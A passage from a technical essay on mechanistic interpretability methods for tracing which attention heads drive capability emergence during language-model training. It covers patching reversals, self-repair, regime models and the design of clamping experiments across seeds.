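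The meaning of intervening on a role is also unclear. Suppose two heads match tokens equally well, but later components use only one head's output. Raising the total matching score by 1 through that head improves performance, but raising it by 1 through the other has no effect, so do(matching = 1) has no single result.

*Latent Assembly* sets a stricter standard for treating an operation as a variable. Researchers need one map that reads the operation's state from the activations and another that writes a chosen state back. They must also show that later components respond correctly to the written state and that the model normally uses that state, because a model can respond to a state it ordinarily ignores. In compiled transformers with identical behavior, changing the state had the predicted effect in all 64 cases when the model used that state and in none of 64 when it used a duplicate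 instead.

*Latent Assembly* also found operations for selecting and reading records in three fully trained language models. To study these operations across checkpoints, a researcher would have to refit and retest the maps each time the representation changed.

A first study could reasonably clamp heads and measure roles. Heads are easy to target because their weights stay in the same place, and role scores can track a function that moves between heads. The analysis should treat each clamp as a separate variable that may influence any of the roles, as in joint causal inference. Labelling a whole role "inhibited" would be wrong if other heads could still perform it.

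## Stable effects: components whose role changes

Spencer and colleagues' regression gives each arrow a single coefficient for the whole time course, which is correct only if each influence keeps its size and sign throughout training. The method also assumes that intervening on one component leaves the equations of all the others unchanged.

Even in the two-weight model, a weight's effect changes during training. The output is ab, so a small increase in a raises the output by b times that increase. As b grows from 0.01 to 0.94, the effect of a grows 94-fold, although the formula for the output stays the same. In a language model, an effect can also change sign.

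### A patch that helps early and harms later

Dahiya and Blondin found such a reversal when models choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy starts near 50 per cent, falls to 32 per cent at step 2,000, and later rises to nearly 100 per cent. In the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, it fell to 29 and 36 per cent respectively. Prediction of ordinary text kept improving during the dip. Accuracy also fell below 50 per cent in all nine additional runs of the smallest model, which used different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

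The dip is only in the model's preference between the two names. At step 2,000, the model gives some other token a higher probability than either name on almost 99 per cent of prompts.

To find the source of the wrong preference, they patched the residual stream in layers 3 to 5 at the second mention of the repeated name, using activations from a prompt with a third name, such as Alice, in that position. The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

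| Checkpoint | Score without the patch | Score with the patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| Step 143,000 | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, +0.920 and −4.126. The reversal therefore comes from removing what the model normally stores at that position, and the inserted name hardly matters. Random vectors helped at both checkpoints when inserted at the first mention, and harmed at both when inserted at the position of the correct name.

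A patch at one position affects every component that reads from it, so Dahiya and Blondin also looked for the heads responsible. Using separate prompts, they selected 21 of the model's 144 heads whose replacement improved the answer at step 2,000. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the score by 0.804. When they changed only the name that the heads read at its first mention, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the new name's logit rose by 2.3. The heads were evidently copying the wrong name to the output.

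Choosing the heads by their effect could have exaggerated their importance. To check this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced 200 other sets of 21 heads, matched by layer, attention and output. Replacing these sets changed the score by between −0.02 and +0.06, compared with +1.09 for the selected set on the same prompts. The result was less clear in a second 160-million-parameter model that they trained, where the best control set raised the score almost as much as the selected one.

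Later in training, replacing the copying heads had a much smaller effect. In the public model, the same 21 heads eventually began to contribute to the right answer. Meanwhile, the head that suppresses the repeated name had become active. Its attention to the second mention rose from under 1 per cent at step 2,000 to 85 per cent at step 3,000. Replacing its output with its average at the end of training lowered the score by 2.66.

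Transplanting this head's final weights closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap in the three models, but multiplying its early output by 16 raised the score only from −0.753 to −0.535. The head had to learn a different computation, so a variable that recorded only its output strength would not capture this change.

The effect of the same kind of patch changed sign in other models and on another task, in which the model has to complete the year a war ended so that it is later than the year the war began.

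| Task and model | Effect early in training | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Names, Pythia 6.9B | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Names, Pythia 12B | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| Names, OLMo-1B | +0.045 | −5.137 |
| Later year, Pythia 160M | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.020 | +0.022 |

The tasks use different scores, so only the signs are comparable between them. Subject-verb agreement shows that a reversal is not inevitable.

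A common rule with a rarer exception seems to be enough to make an effect change sign. Dahiya and Blondin trained small transformers on sequences of three symbols. The right answer was usually the last symbol, but it was the middle one when the last symbol repeated the first. Accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs, and the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol changed sign in nine of them.

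### What a single coefficient would report

Suppose a researcher measures the score with and without the patch at several checkpoints and fits

score = αₜ + βD

where D is 1 with the patch and 0 without it, and αₜ is a separate constant for each checkpoint. The best-fitting β is the average of the effects at the individual checkpoints. For simplicity, the table assumes an effect of +0.953 at every early checkpoint and −4.123 at every late one.

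| Early checkpoints | Late checkpoints | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | −4.05 |
| 8 | 8 | −1.59 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.00 |
| 15 | 1 | +0.64 |

Pythia's evenly spaced checkpoints resemble the first row, where the estimate is close to the effect in the trained model and does not show that the patch once helped. In the third row, the effects from the two periods cancel out, so the patch explains none of the variation even though it has a large effect at every checkpoint. With 32 measurements, Spencer and colleagues' formula would make the arrow 5.7 times less well supported than no arrow.

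Saving more checkpoints around an abrupt change helps recover the order of events, but it also moves the data from the first row towards the third. Analysing closely spaced checkpoints therefore requires a model whose coefficients can vary.

### Different heads at different checkpoints

A group of attention heads can have a steadier influence than its individual members. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared a model's vectors for the word in two sentences and calculated how much of the variation in people's similarity ratings these comparisons explained. In the 14-million-parameter model, this share levelled off at about 15 per cent by training step 2,000.

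Two heads in the third layer increasingly attended from the noun to the word before it as the model improved. Rivière and Trott disabled them at every checkpoint by overwriting their query and key matrices. Disabling head 1 did more harm early in training, and disabling head 2 did more harm later, a shift they call "passing the baton". Disabling both reduced performance more consistently.

The heads may not have passed on exactly the same function, though. In phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", while head 2 attended mostly to "of". The test sentences always placed the informative word directly before the noun, so either behaviour works on them.

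Rivière and Trott also summarised their ablations in a regression with one coefficient for all checkpoints. Disabling the target heads reduced the explained share by 0.03 more than disabling control heads. That average does not show that one head mattered early and the other late. When they let the effect vary with the training step, it grew over training.

Heads can also enter and leave a circuit during fine-tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) identified the circuit for mathematical problems every 100 steps in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. During training on worked solutions, most heads that joined the circuit stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads joined and dropped out again, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Some of this turnover may come from the method, which keeps only the highest-ranked connections, so a head near the cut-off can drop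 out after a tiny change.

The sign of an effect can also depend on the task. When Park and colleagues halved the outputs of several heads that had emerged early in reinforcement learning, the model's score on a difficult competition fell from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, while its score on an easier set of problems rose from 56 to 63 per cent. A coefficient estimated for one task's score is therefore weak evidence about the effect on another's.

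### Self-repair and preemption

Ablating a component can also change how other components behave. In self-repair, later components compensate for the ablated one within the same forward pass. The underlying arrangement is called preemption, in which a primary component normally performs a function and prevents a backup from performing it.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) explain preemption with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, but if she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

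Suppose a primary head adds 1 to a task score, and a backup adds 0.8 only when the primary head is missing.

| Ablated | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| Primary head | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Backup head | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1.0 |
| Primary head, with the backup held at its normal output of 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Ablating each head separately lowers the score by a total of 0.2, but the two heads together account for the whole score. Ablating the primary head while holding the backup at its normal output shows how much the primary head contributes in the intact model.

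Self-repair is consistent with the definition of the do-operator, because the ablation sets only one component and the backup head responds to its new input with unchanged weights. The problem arises when a linear equation is fitted to ordinary runs. In those runs the primary head is always active and the backup is always inactive, so the fitted equation gives the backup a constant output. That equation fails under ablation, which makes it look as if the intervention had altered two components.

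In GPT-2 small, self-repair can reverse the ranking of heads. The circuit that chooses the right name has a group of primary heads, which copy the name to the output, and a group of backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the damage from replacing a group's outputs with outputs from a different prompt. They repeated the measurement while holding various sets of later components at their normal values, so that those components could not compensate, and averaged the results.

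| Group | Scored alone | With compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Primary heads | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup heads | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups seem five times as important as the primary heads when scored alone, but the primary heads score about twice as high as the backups when compensation is blocked. The score of 0.74 also suggests that the backups are active in the intact model, unlike in the simple example, although some of the damage may come from what the other prompt's outputs add.

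*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason for such results. A patching score includes both the effect that passes through the component itself and interaction effects that depend on the state of other components. In the same GPT-2 circuit, these interactions can hide a component or exaggerate its importance.

Backups also make ablations harder to compare across checkpoints. In the simple example, ablating the primary head has an effect of 1.0 before the backup develops and 0.2 afterwards. A researcher who plotted this effect over training might conclude that the primary head had lost its role, even though its function was exactly the same at both checkpoints.

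### Heads that matter as a group

The loss from ablating several heads together can far exceed the sum of their separate losses. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories, some of which included a secret code that the model later had to recall. Four first-layer heads learned to attend to the place where the code had appeared. The table gives the model's accuracy at step 4,000.

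| Ablated | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.843 | 0 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The losses from ablating each head alone add up to 0.366, about half the loss from ablating all four together. The heads probably supply overlapping information, and later layers need only some of it. Self-repair among the four cannot explain the difference, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and cannot respond to each other within a forward pass.

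The pass/fail score could account for part of the excess. If each head adds to the right code's logit, the model still answers correctly after losing one head's contribution, as long as that logit remains the highest. Losing several contributions can drop it below another code's logit. The effects could then be additive in the logits but not in accuracy. Repeating the ablations with a continuous score would show how much of the excess remains.

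The effect of the four heads as a group was fairly stable over training. Ablating them together worsened performance by 0.586 at step 800 and by 0.822 at step 10,000. A constant coefficient would therefore suit a variable for the whole group better than a variable whose effect changed sign.

### The replacement value

An ablation's effect also depends on what replaces the removed output. Dahiya and Blondin compared two replacements for the early MLP blocks of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, at the checkpoint where its accuracy on the name task was lowest. Outputs from matched prompts without a repeated name raised accuracy from 29.7 to 60.3 per cent, which is above chance, while average outputs raised it to 46.7 per cent, still below chance.

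Rivière and Trott disabled the attention heads in two ways. Setting the query and key matrices to zero gave the difference of 0.03 mentioned above, and copying in the matrices from the first training step gave a difference of 0.05. The results of the two methods cannot match at the beginning of training, because at step 1 the copied matrices are the ones the model already has. Copying them in changes nothing at that step, while zeroing them changes the model.

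Replacing a head's output with its average causes a related problem, because the average changes as the model learns. If a researcher recomputes the average at each checkpoint, the ablation inserts a different value every time. If they use one average throughout, it may be unlike anything the head produces at most checkpoints. A difference between two ablation effects can therefore come from the replacement as well as from the head. Running the series with two replacement values would show which changes depend on the choice of replacement. The random and matched replacements at the second mention of the name agreed closely, so that reversal does not depend on this choice.

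### Coefficients that vary

If an effect changes because another component develops, the regression can include that component. For the patch on the name task, a simple version is

effect of the patch = c + d · s

where s measures the suppressing head. Using the head's attention to the repeated name as s, the first and last checkpoints give c = 1.00 and d = −5.49. The formula then predicts an effect of −3.66 at step 3,000. Using the head's direct contribution to the repeated name's logit instead, which grew more slowly, it predicts −0.12. Both versions fit the two known effects exactly, because any two points lie on a line. Measuring the patch at step 3,000 would help to decide between them.

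This remedy needs only one extra coefficient, but the researcher has to know which component is responsible. A regime model does not require this. It divides training into periods and gives each its own coefficients:

x(t) = αₛ + Bₛ · x(t − 1) + noise

Here s is the period to which checkpoint t belongs, and the matrix Bₛ contains the influences during that period.

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that finds such periods automatically but does not infer causal arrows. The method describes each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model then assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical statistics, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

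Hu and colleagues used 40 training runs each for modular addition and a standard image classification task. The modular addition runs passed through the states along different paths, and some learned the task thousands of epochs earlier than others. The image classification runs all passed through the same states in the same order. A causal analysis that pools runs by training step would therefore mix different periods of training for modular addition, but less so for image classification.

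The number of variables has to stay small because the averages, variances and covariances must be estimated for each state. With 14 statistics, there are 119 of these numbers (14 averages and 105 variances and covariances), compared with 10,584 if the variables were one score for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Periods based on the weights may also be too coarse for a particular capability. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs for each of five Pythia sizes. They describe two phases consistent across the runs, from about step 1,000 to 10,000 and from 10,000 to 100,000. The suppressing head in the name task became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000, within the first phase.

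Dividing training at the point where the capability appears leaves the score low throughout one period and high throughout the next, so neither regression has much of the rise to explain. A boundary based on another variable, such as the suppressing head's attention, would avoid defining the periods by the outcome, but that variable and the score may change at almost the same time.

The main drawback of separate periods is that each has less data. The table shows the share of the variation that one head must explain before it is as likely that the head is a parent as that no head is. The shares are calculated with Spencer and colleagues' formula and prior, for a shortlist of 12 heads.

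| Observations in the period | Share that one parent must explain |
|---|---|
| 32 | 25% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 4 | More than 100% |

In the public 160-million-parameter Pythia model, only two of the evenly spaced checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, come before the suppressing head becomes active. Four runs would provide eight observations of this early period, enough to detect only a very strong influence. With one or two runs, even a perfect fit would not be enough to detect an influence.

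Dahiya and Blondin's own model has a checkpoint every 50 steps around the dip. This was enough to show that copying was reliably harmful by step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads became reliably helpful only at step 6,000. A single run cannot show how this order varies between runs.

The ten runs per size that van der Wal and colleagues describe would give 20 observations at steps 1,000 and 2,000 and lower the required share to 38 per cent. But these runs include no clamps, and a given head may do different things in different runs. In one GPT-2 model that Dahiya and Blondin examined, the main suppressing head was head 10 of layer 10, while in another it was head 7 of the same layer. Xu found different sets of heads in six runs of the same model. Pooling runs therefore requires variables that represent roles rather than individual heads, or a way to match heads between runs.

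### Mixtures of causal graphs

Another approach treats the data as a mixture of several causal graphs without identifying which graph each observation came from. Varici, Katz and colleagues (2024) study how much interventions can reveal about such a mixture in *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs*. Each graph must be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), meaning that its arrows form no loops, but the arrows may run in opposite directions in different graphs, so A can influence B early in training and B can influence A later.

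Mixing creates false connections. Suppose the scores of two unrelated heads both average 0 in the early half of the data and 4 in the late half, with a standard deviation of 1 in each half. Their correlation is zero within either half but 0.8 over all the data, and controlling for other heads' scores cannot remove it. Varici and colleagues call this an emergent pair, a connection that appears in the mixture although no graph in the mixture contains it. Any two heads that develop during training could form such a pair.

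Interventions can distinguish these pairs from real arrows, but some may have to set many variables at once. To identify all of a variable's parents, a researcher must be able to intervene on one more variable at once than the variable has parents across all the graphs. One circuit discussed earlier had 24 components at step 1,000. If all of them were parents of the task score, some interventions would have to set 25 components together. The number of interventions in Varici and colleagues' algorithm also grows with the square of the number of variables. Each intervention needs only forward passes for arrows within a checkpoint, but for arrows between checkpoints it needs at least one training run, and usually several to test whether two variables are independent.

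A mixture model also provides less information than a regime model. The algorithm finds every arrow that exists in at least one graph, but the separate graphs can't be identified without further assumptions. For the name task, it could show that the state at the second mention influences the score, but not whether or when that influence changed sign. A mixture also ignores each observation's training step, which researchers always know and which is the best available evidence of which period the observation came from. Mixtures are therefore more useful for checking whether an arrow ever exists than for explaining an abrupt change.

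### Ablating sets and holding backups fixed

To account for self-repair, researchers have to change their measurements as well as the model. They first have to find a head's backups, and can then either ablate them together with the head or hold them at their normal outputs while ablating the head.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component. In the simple example above, ablating either would cost nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead ranks components by how much their effect grows once the primary ones are gone:

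growth = loss from ablating the component after removing the primary set − loss from ablating it alone

In the example, this value is 0.8 for the backup and 0 for an irrelevant head. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2's name circuit. But it starts from a known primary set, and a backup may not exist yet at an early checkpoint, so a researcher would have to repeat the search during training.

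Holding every later component fixed is simpler but removes too much of a component's effect. A previous-token head helps repeat a pattern only through an induction head in a later layer. If the induction head is held fixed, ablating the previous-token head has no effect on the repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that holding all later heads fixed made their search for circuits worse in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3, it helped find heads specific to one task but worsened the other two measures of circuit quality.

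Testing every combination of heads quickly becomes impractical. A shortlist of 12 heads has 66 pairs and 4,095 possible sets, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 10,296 pairs. *Slaying the Hydra* avoids exhaustive testing with JuntaLearner, which samples sets of heads and gradually favours those whose removal does the most damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, this took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than separate patching. Applying it to 154 checkpoints of a model like Llama would take roughly 40 hours.

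In many cases, choosing heads as a set may be only modestly better than ranking them by their separate effects. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on a measure of how completely removing the chosen heads destroys performance, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.64 for ranking. Testing sets matters most when some heads act as backups or overlap with others, so testing pairs of shortlisted heads at a few checkpoints is a reasonable start.

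At saved checkpoints, these measurements need more forward passes but no new training runs. Clamping each of the 12 heads and each of their 66 pairs during training would take 78 runs per seed. Clamping a backup during training also stops it from learning, so the experiment clamps two heads instead of one. A backup left free can take over, as when a model trained without a certain head learns another route. Comparing runs with the backup clamped and free would show how much of the capability depends on that compensation, but it doubles the number of runs.

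## An experiment that could identify the drivers

Causal discovery infers influences that nobody has measured directly, so it is useful only when measuring them would take a lot of time or compute. Researchers can measure the effects of attention heads directly, because ablating heads in saved checkpoints takes little compute. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 144 attention heads and 154 public checkpoints, which makes 22,176 single-head ablations. With 5,000 tokens of test prompts for each, one A100 (a common data-centre GPU) could run them all in about five minutes, plus the time to load the checkpoints. Ablating all 10,296 pairs of heads at every checkpoint would take about six hours.

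Intervening during training costs far more. A run of 5,000 steps, the length that Baherwani and colleagues used for their own models, covers about 10 billion tokens and would take the same GPU about 21 hours. Clamping each head separately in three seeds requires 144 × 3 = 432 runs, or more than a year of GPU time. If eight group interventions were enough, three seeds would require only 24 runs, or three weeks. (These times assume two operations per parameter and token for a forward pass, six for training, and a GPU running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.)

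### How many interventions are enough

The number eight comes from a theorem. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that the causal graph on N variables never requires more than

⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

experiments, and that some graphs require this many. The brackets mean rounding down. For 144 heads, log₂ 144 is 7.17, so the bound is 8.

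The proof deals with the heads in pairs. An experiment that sets head A and leaves head B free shows whether A influences B directly, but not whether B influences A. Each pair therefore needs a second experiment, which either sets B and leaves A free or leaves both free. One way to cover every pair is to give each head a different eight-digit code of zeros and ones, leaving out 11111111. The first experiment sets every head whose first digit is 1, the second sets every head whose second digit is 1, and so on.

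The theorem assumes no feedback, no hidden common causes and no selection of runs by their outcome. It also assumes that influences never cancel exactly, and that each experiment reveals for certain which variables are independent.

Because of that last assumption, an experiment can't be a single training run. In the theorem, an experiment is a choice of which heads to set. The researcher gives each of those heads its own random value and repeats the run with new values until the dependences are clear. To pass a test at the 5 per cent level, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 with three runs, but only 0.36 with 30. Eight experiments of 30 runs each would take 240 runs, over half of the original 432. *Estimation Rates for Sparse Linear Cyclic Causal Models* (2019) also distinguishes the number of experiments from the number of observations. It divides a total number of observations among the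 experiments, and the accuracy of the graph depends on that total.

Other theorems allow feedback. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows that, when influences are linear, nine well-chosen experiments are enough for 126 variables and ten are enough for 252. In general, K experiments are enough for as many variables as there are ways to choose half of K items, rounded down. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (Mokhtarian, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2022) does not assume linearity, and its result is much less favourable. In the worst case, at least as many experiments are needed as there are variables in the largest group whose members all influence one another, directly or indirectly.

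| Conditions | Experiments for 144 heads | Experiments for 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no hidden causes | 8 | 4 |
| Feedback and hidden causes, linear influences | 10 | 6 |
| Feedback among all heads, nonlinear influences, no hidden causes | At least 144 | At least 12 |

Under the conditions in the last row, at least one experiment would also have to clamp 143 of the 144 heads. Gradient descent gives every head some influence on every other, so the saving could disappear. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) notes that ordinary data can already help by narrowing a graph with feedback to a set of equivalent graphs, if influences are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed.

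Even the designs with eight or ten experiments set about half of the heads at a time. A model with 72 clamped heads might never acquire the capability, and then every run would give the same result. Eberhardt and colleagues also have a bound for experiments that set at most k variables:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

With groups of eight heads this gives 17 + 27 = 44 experiments, or 132 runs if each experiment had only three.

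These theorems assume one measurement of each variable per run. A time course also records which change came first, so it could need fewer interventions than the bound. Spencer and colleagues inhibited only two of their 48 proteins. So 24 runs might be enough, but this is not guaranteed. Shortlisting 12 heads is a safer way to reduce the number of runs, since six groups of six heads cover the shortlist even with feedback, provided that the influences are roughly linear.

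### Seeds as independent replicates

Saving more checkpoints cannot make up for having few seeds. Each run has only one time at which the capability appears, however often the researcher measures it. If measurements from the same run have a correlation of ρ, m of them are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent measurements for comparing runs. With 150 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Ten runs would fill 1,500 rows of a table but contain about as much information on this question as 11 independent observations.

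Three seeds are too few for testing many heads. Suppose that clamping any head shifts the time of emergence slightly and at random, delaying it half the time. The chance that clamping a given head delays the capability in all three seeds is then one in eight, so we would expect 18 of the 144 heads to do so by luck. With ten seeds, the chance of a delay in every seed falls to about one in a thousand for each head.

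Random variation between seeds is large for some capabilities. Besides the smaller models that never learned to repeat a string, Baherwani and colleagues note that most seeds cannot choose between Mary and John even at 124 million parameters. In their artificial task with random bits, different seeds learned the parts in different orders.

The variation can also split runs into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do addition, using hundreds of seeds. They trained the models on sums up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, one cluster of runs did well and another did badly, with few in between. The clusters remained when they used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

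An average over seeds can hide such clusters. If a clamp lowers the share of successful runs from nine in ten to five in ten, the successful runs may still learn at the usual time. The analysis therefore has to record both whether the capability appeared and when. A run that ends without the capability should count as "later than the last step" rather than be excluded.

van der Wal and colleagues found more stability in Pythia. Only two of their 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, stood out as having unusual accuracy, and these also had sudden spikes in loss. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers at the end of training. Average accuracy can be similar across seeds while the timing of one capability is not. In their runs, the seed also changes both the starting weights and the composition of the batches. An experimenter who wants to know which of the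 two affects timing has to vary them separately.

Zhao and colleagues found a way to get many runs with less compute. They took a trained model with 500 million parameters, gave its last attention layer and unembedding matrix new random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some models never learned the answer format and scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But all 80 models share their earlier layers, so they are not independent replicates of how the heads in those layers develop.

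### The design

A first study could use a 160-million-parameter model and a simple capability, such as completing a word that has already appeared in the text. That ability emerged within 5,000 steps in Baherwani and colleagues' own runs, but string repetition did not. They trained on a different collection of web text because the original Pythia data was no longer available. A new study should therefore save its training data and record the order in which the model sees it.

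The researcher first trains ten models with different seeds and finds when the capability appears in each. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search, which needs eight tests for 154 checkpoints. Binary search works only if models keep a capability once they have it, which they had checked. Clamped models might lose it, so the researcher should test every checkpoint of those models.

The researcher then uses frozen checkpoints to find candidates. Ablations should include groups of heads and cover several points in training, since Rivière and Trott found heads whose importance changed over time. Transplants from just after emergence can add heads that the earlier model lacked. Head numbers don't match between seeds, so the researcher should define each of the 12 places on the shortlist by role, such as "strongest previous-token head".

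Next, the researcher returns to a checkpoint 1,000 steps before the capability appears and starts seven branches from it, all with the same weights, optimizer state and upcoming data. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a smaller experiment of this kind, which restored matching states and compared the effects of applying or skipping an update. One branch has no clamp and should reproduce the original run. In each of the other six, the researcher clamps a group of six shortlisted heads, with every shortlisted head in three groups. Reshuffling the groups for each of the ten seeds gives 60 different combinations.

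The clamp should keep each chosen head as it was at the branch point. For every batch, the researcher runs the old checkpoint on the same text and inserts those heads' attention patterns into the model in training. The software by Singh and colleagues allows such input-dependent clamps, although it is written for small transformers. The clamp changes nothing at the moment of branching, so it causes no sudden damage and only prevents the heads from developing new attention patterns.

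After 500 steps, the researcher releases the clamp and trains for another 1,000. The resulting delay shows how much the rest of the network could learn during the clamp. In the two-weight model, holding b at its starting value for the first 100 steps delays reaching an output of 0.9 by about 98 steps, because the model learns almost nothing while b is fixed. Holding a for the same period delays it by only about 32 steps, because b keeps growing.

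Another branch in each seed clamps six heads outside the shortlist, matched by layer. Barez and colleagues recommend random controls of matched size for ablations. Such controls are even more important for interventions during training, because any disturbance can shift the time of emergence somewhat. These branches measure the size of that shift.

| Type of run | Number | Cost in full runs |
|---|---|---|
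| Ordinary runs | 10 | 10 |
| Branches without a clamp | 10 | 3 |
| Branches with shortlisted heads clamped | 60 | 20 |
| Branches with other heads clamped | 10 | 3 |
| Branches reserved for testing predictions | 30 | 10 |

The total is about 46 full runs, which would take six weeks on one GPU, compared with more than a year for 432 runs. A few branches should start well before the main branch point, because a component may matter only early in training, as the class-selective units in the image classifier did.

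Each branch needs measurements every ten steps. Saving the weights that often would take about 11 terabytes for the 110 branches, so it is easier to calculate the scores during training and save the weights every 100 steps. The measurements should include the log-probability of the right answer, the strength of each role, and each candidate's ablation effect. Baherwani and colleagues found that a capability emerges at different times for different prompts. A score averaged over 100 prompts could therefore rise smoothly even if the score on every prompt jumped suddenly, so the researcher should keep each prompt's scores separately.

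The record should also include a few unrelated capabilities. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all behaviours tested. If a clamp delays word completion by 400 steps and two other abilities by 50 steps each, its specificity is 400/500 = 0.8. A clamp that delays all three abilities equally would score 0.33.

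The researcher can then fit several versions of the causal dynamic Bayesian network. The simplest leaves out the clamps. The others add intervention terms, same-step arrows for feedback, and separate coefficients for different periods. To predict a clamped run, each version starts from the measurements at the branch point and predicts one checkpoint at a time, using each prediction to make the next, until the predicted task score passes the chosen threshold. This is harder than predicting each checkpoint from the actual measurements at the previous one, because small errors accumulate.

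### Estimating effects without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, estimate how a model would have turned out if it had skipped the updates from one stage of training. They need no second training run. For ordinary gradient descent, the calculation starts with the change w that one update made to the weights, and follows it through each later step:

w ← (I − ηH)w

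Here η is the learning rate and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the weights the model actually had. Multiplying the final w by the gradient of the task score gives the estimated effect of that update. The estimated effect of a whole stage is the sum of the estimates for its updates. Zhang and colleagues' full version also accounts for momentum, weight decay and changes in the learning rate.

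They compared the estimates with the results of actual retraining. On handwritten digits, the correlation across test images averaged 0.95. For a classifier of faces trained in three stages, it was 0.55 for the first stage, 0.70 for the second and 0.84 for the third. For comments labelled as toxic or not, it was at least 0.86 at every stage. A high correlation shows the method ranks the test examples well, but the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were four times too small.

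One could apply the same calculation to a single component by skipping only the updates to its weights. The two-weight model shows where this would fail. Suppose b misses its updates for the first 100 steps and then learns normally.

| Step | True effect on the output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The estimate is good at first, but by step 300 it misses about three quarters of the effect. It assumes that the altered model would have responded to each later update as the real one did, but the altered model is still on its plateau while the real one is already climbing. Zhang and colleagues' error bound grows with the square of the skipped updates and exponentially with the amount of training that remains, so early interventions are the hardest to estimate. Estimation is even harder when a capability emerges abruptly, because small differences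 before the rise can become large ones.

The method is also computationally demanding for large models. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each layer separately or using only the last one, but either would leave out the influence of heads in one layer on those in another. Their formulas are for gradient descent with momentum, whereas language models usually train with Adam. The estimates are best used to choose which heads to clamp and when, with real branches to measure the effects.

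### Predicting interventions and seeds left out of the fit

Nobody knows the true graph for a language model, so we have to judge a method by its predictions. Biologists faced the same problem in the DREAM challenges, a series of public competitions in network inference. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* reports the criticism that researchers should predict only what they can measure, since a network is itself a model.

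A later challenge followed this principle with data similar to Spencer and colleagues'. According to *Prophetic Granger Causality to infer gene regulatory networks*, participants received protein measurements at seven time points in four breast cancer cell lines, and the organisers withheld the data for one inhibitor and evaluated 73 methods. *DREAMTools* describes two of the tasks. In one, teams submitted causal networks, which the organisers assessed using the withheld data. In the other, teams predicted the proteins' time courses under an inhibitor they had not seen.

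The training experiment can use both kinds of test. The researcher fits the model on seven seeds and predicts the other three. Predicting single omitted checkpoints would be too easy, because the neighbouring checkpoints nearly determine the result. In all ten seeds, the 30 reserved branches test new interventions on the head the graph ranks as most important, a head it ranks as irrelevant, and a pair it predicts will compensate for each other. The researcher should write down the expected delays before running these branches. Barez and colleagues point out that almost all evidence for early signs of a capability is retrospective, because researchers chose the sign after seeing the finished mechanism.

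### Recovering a planted dependency

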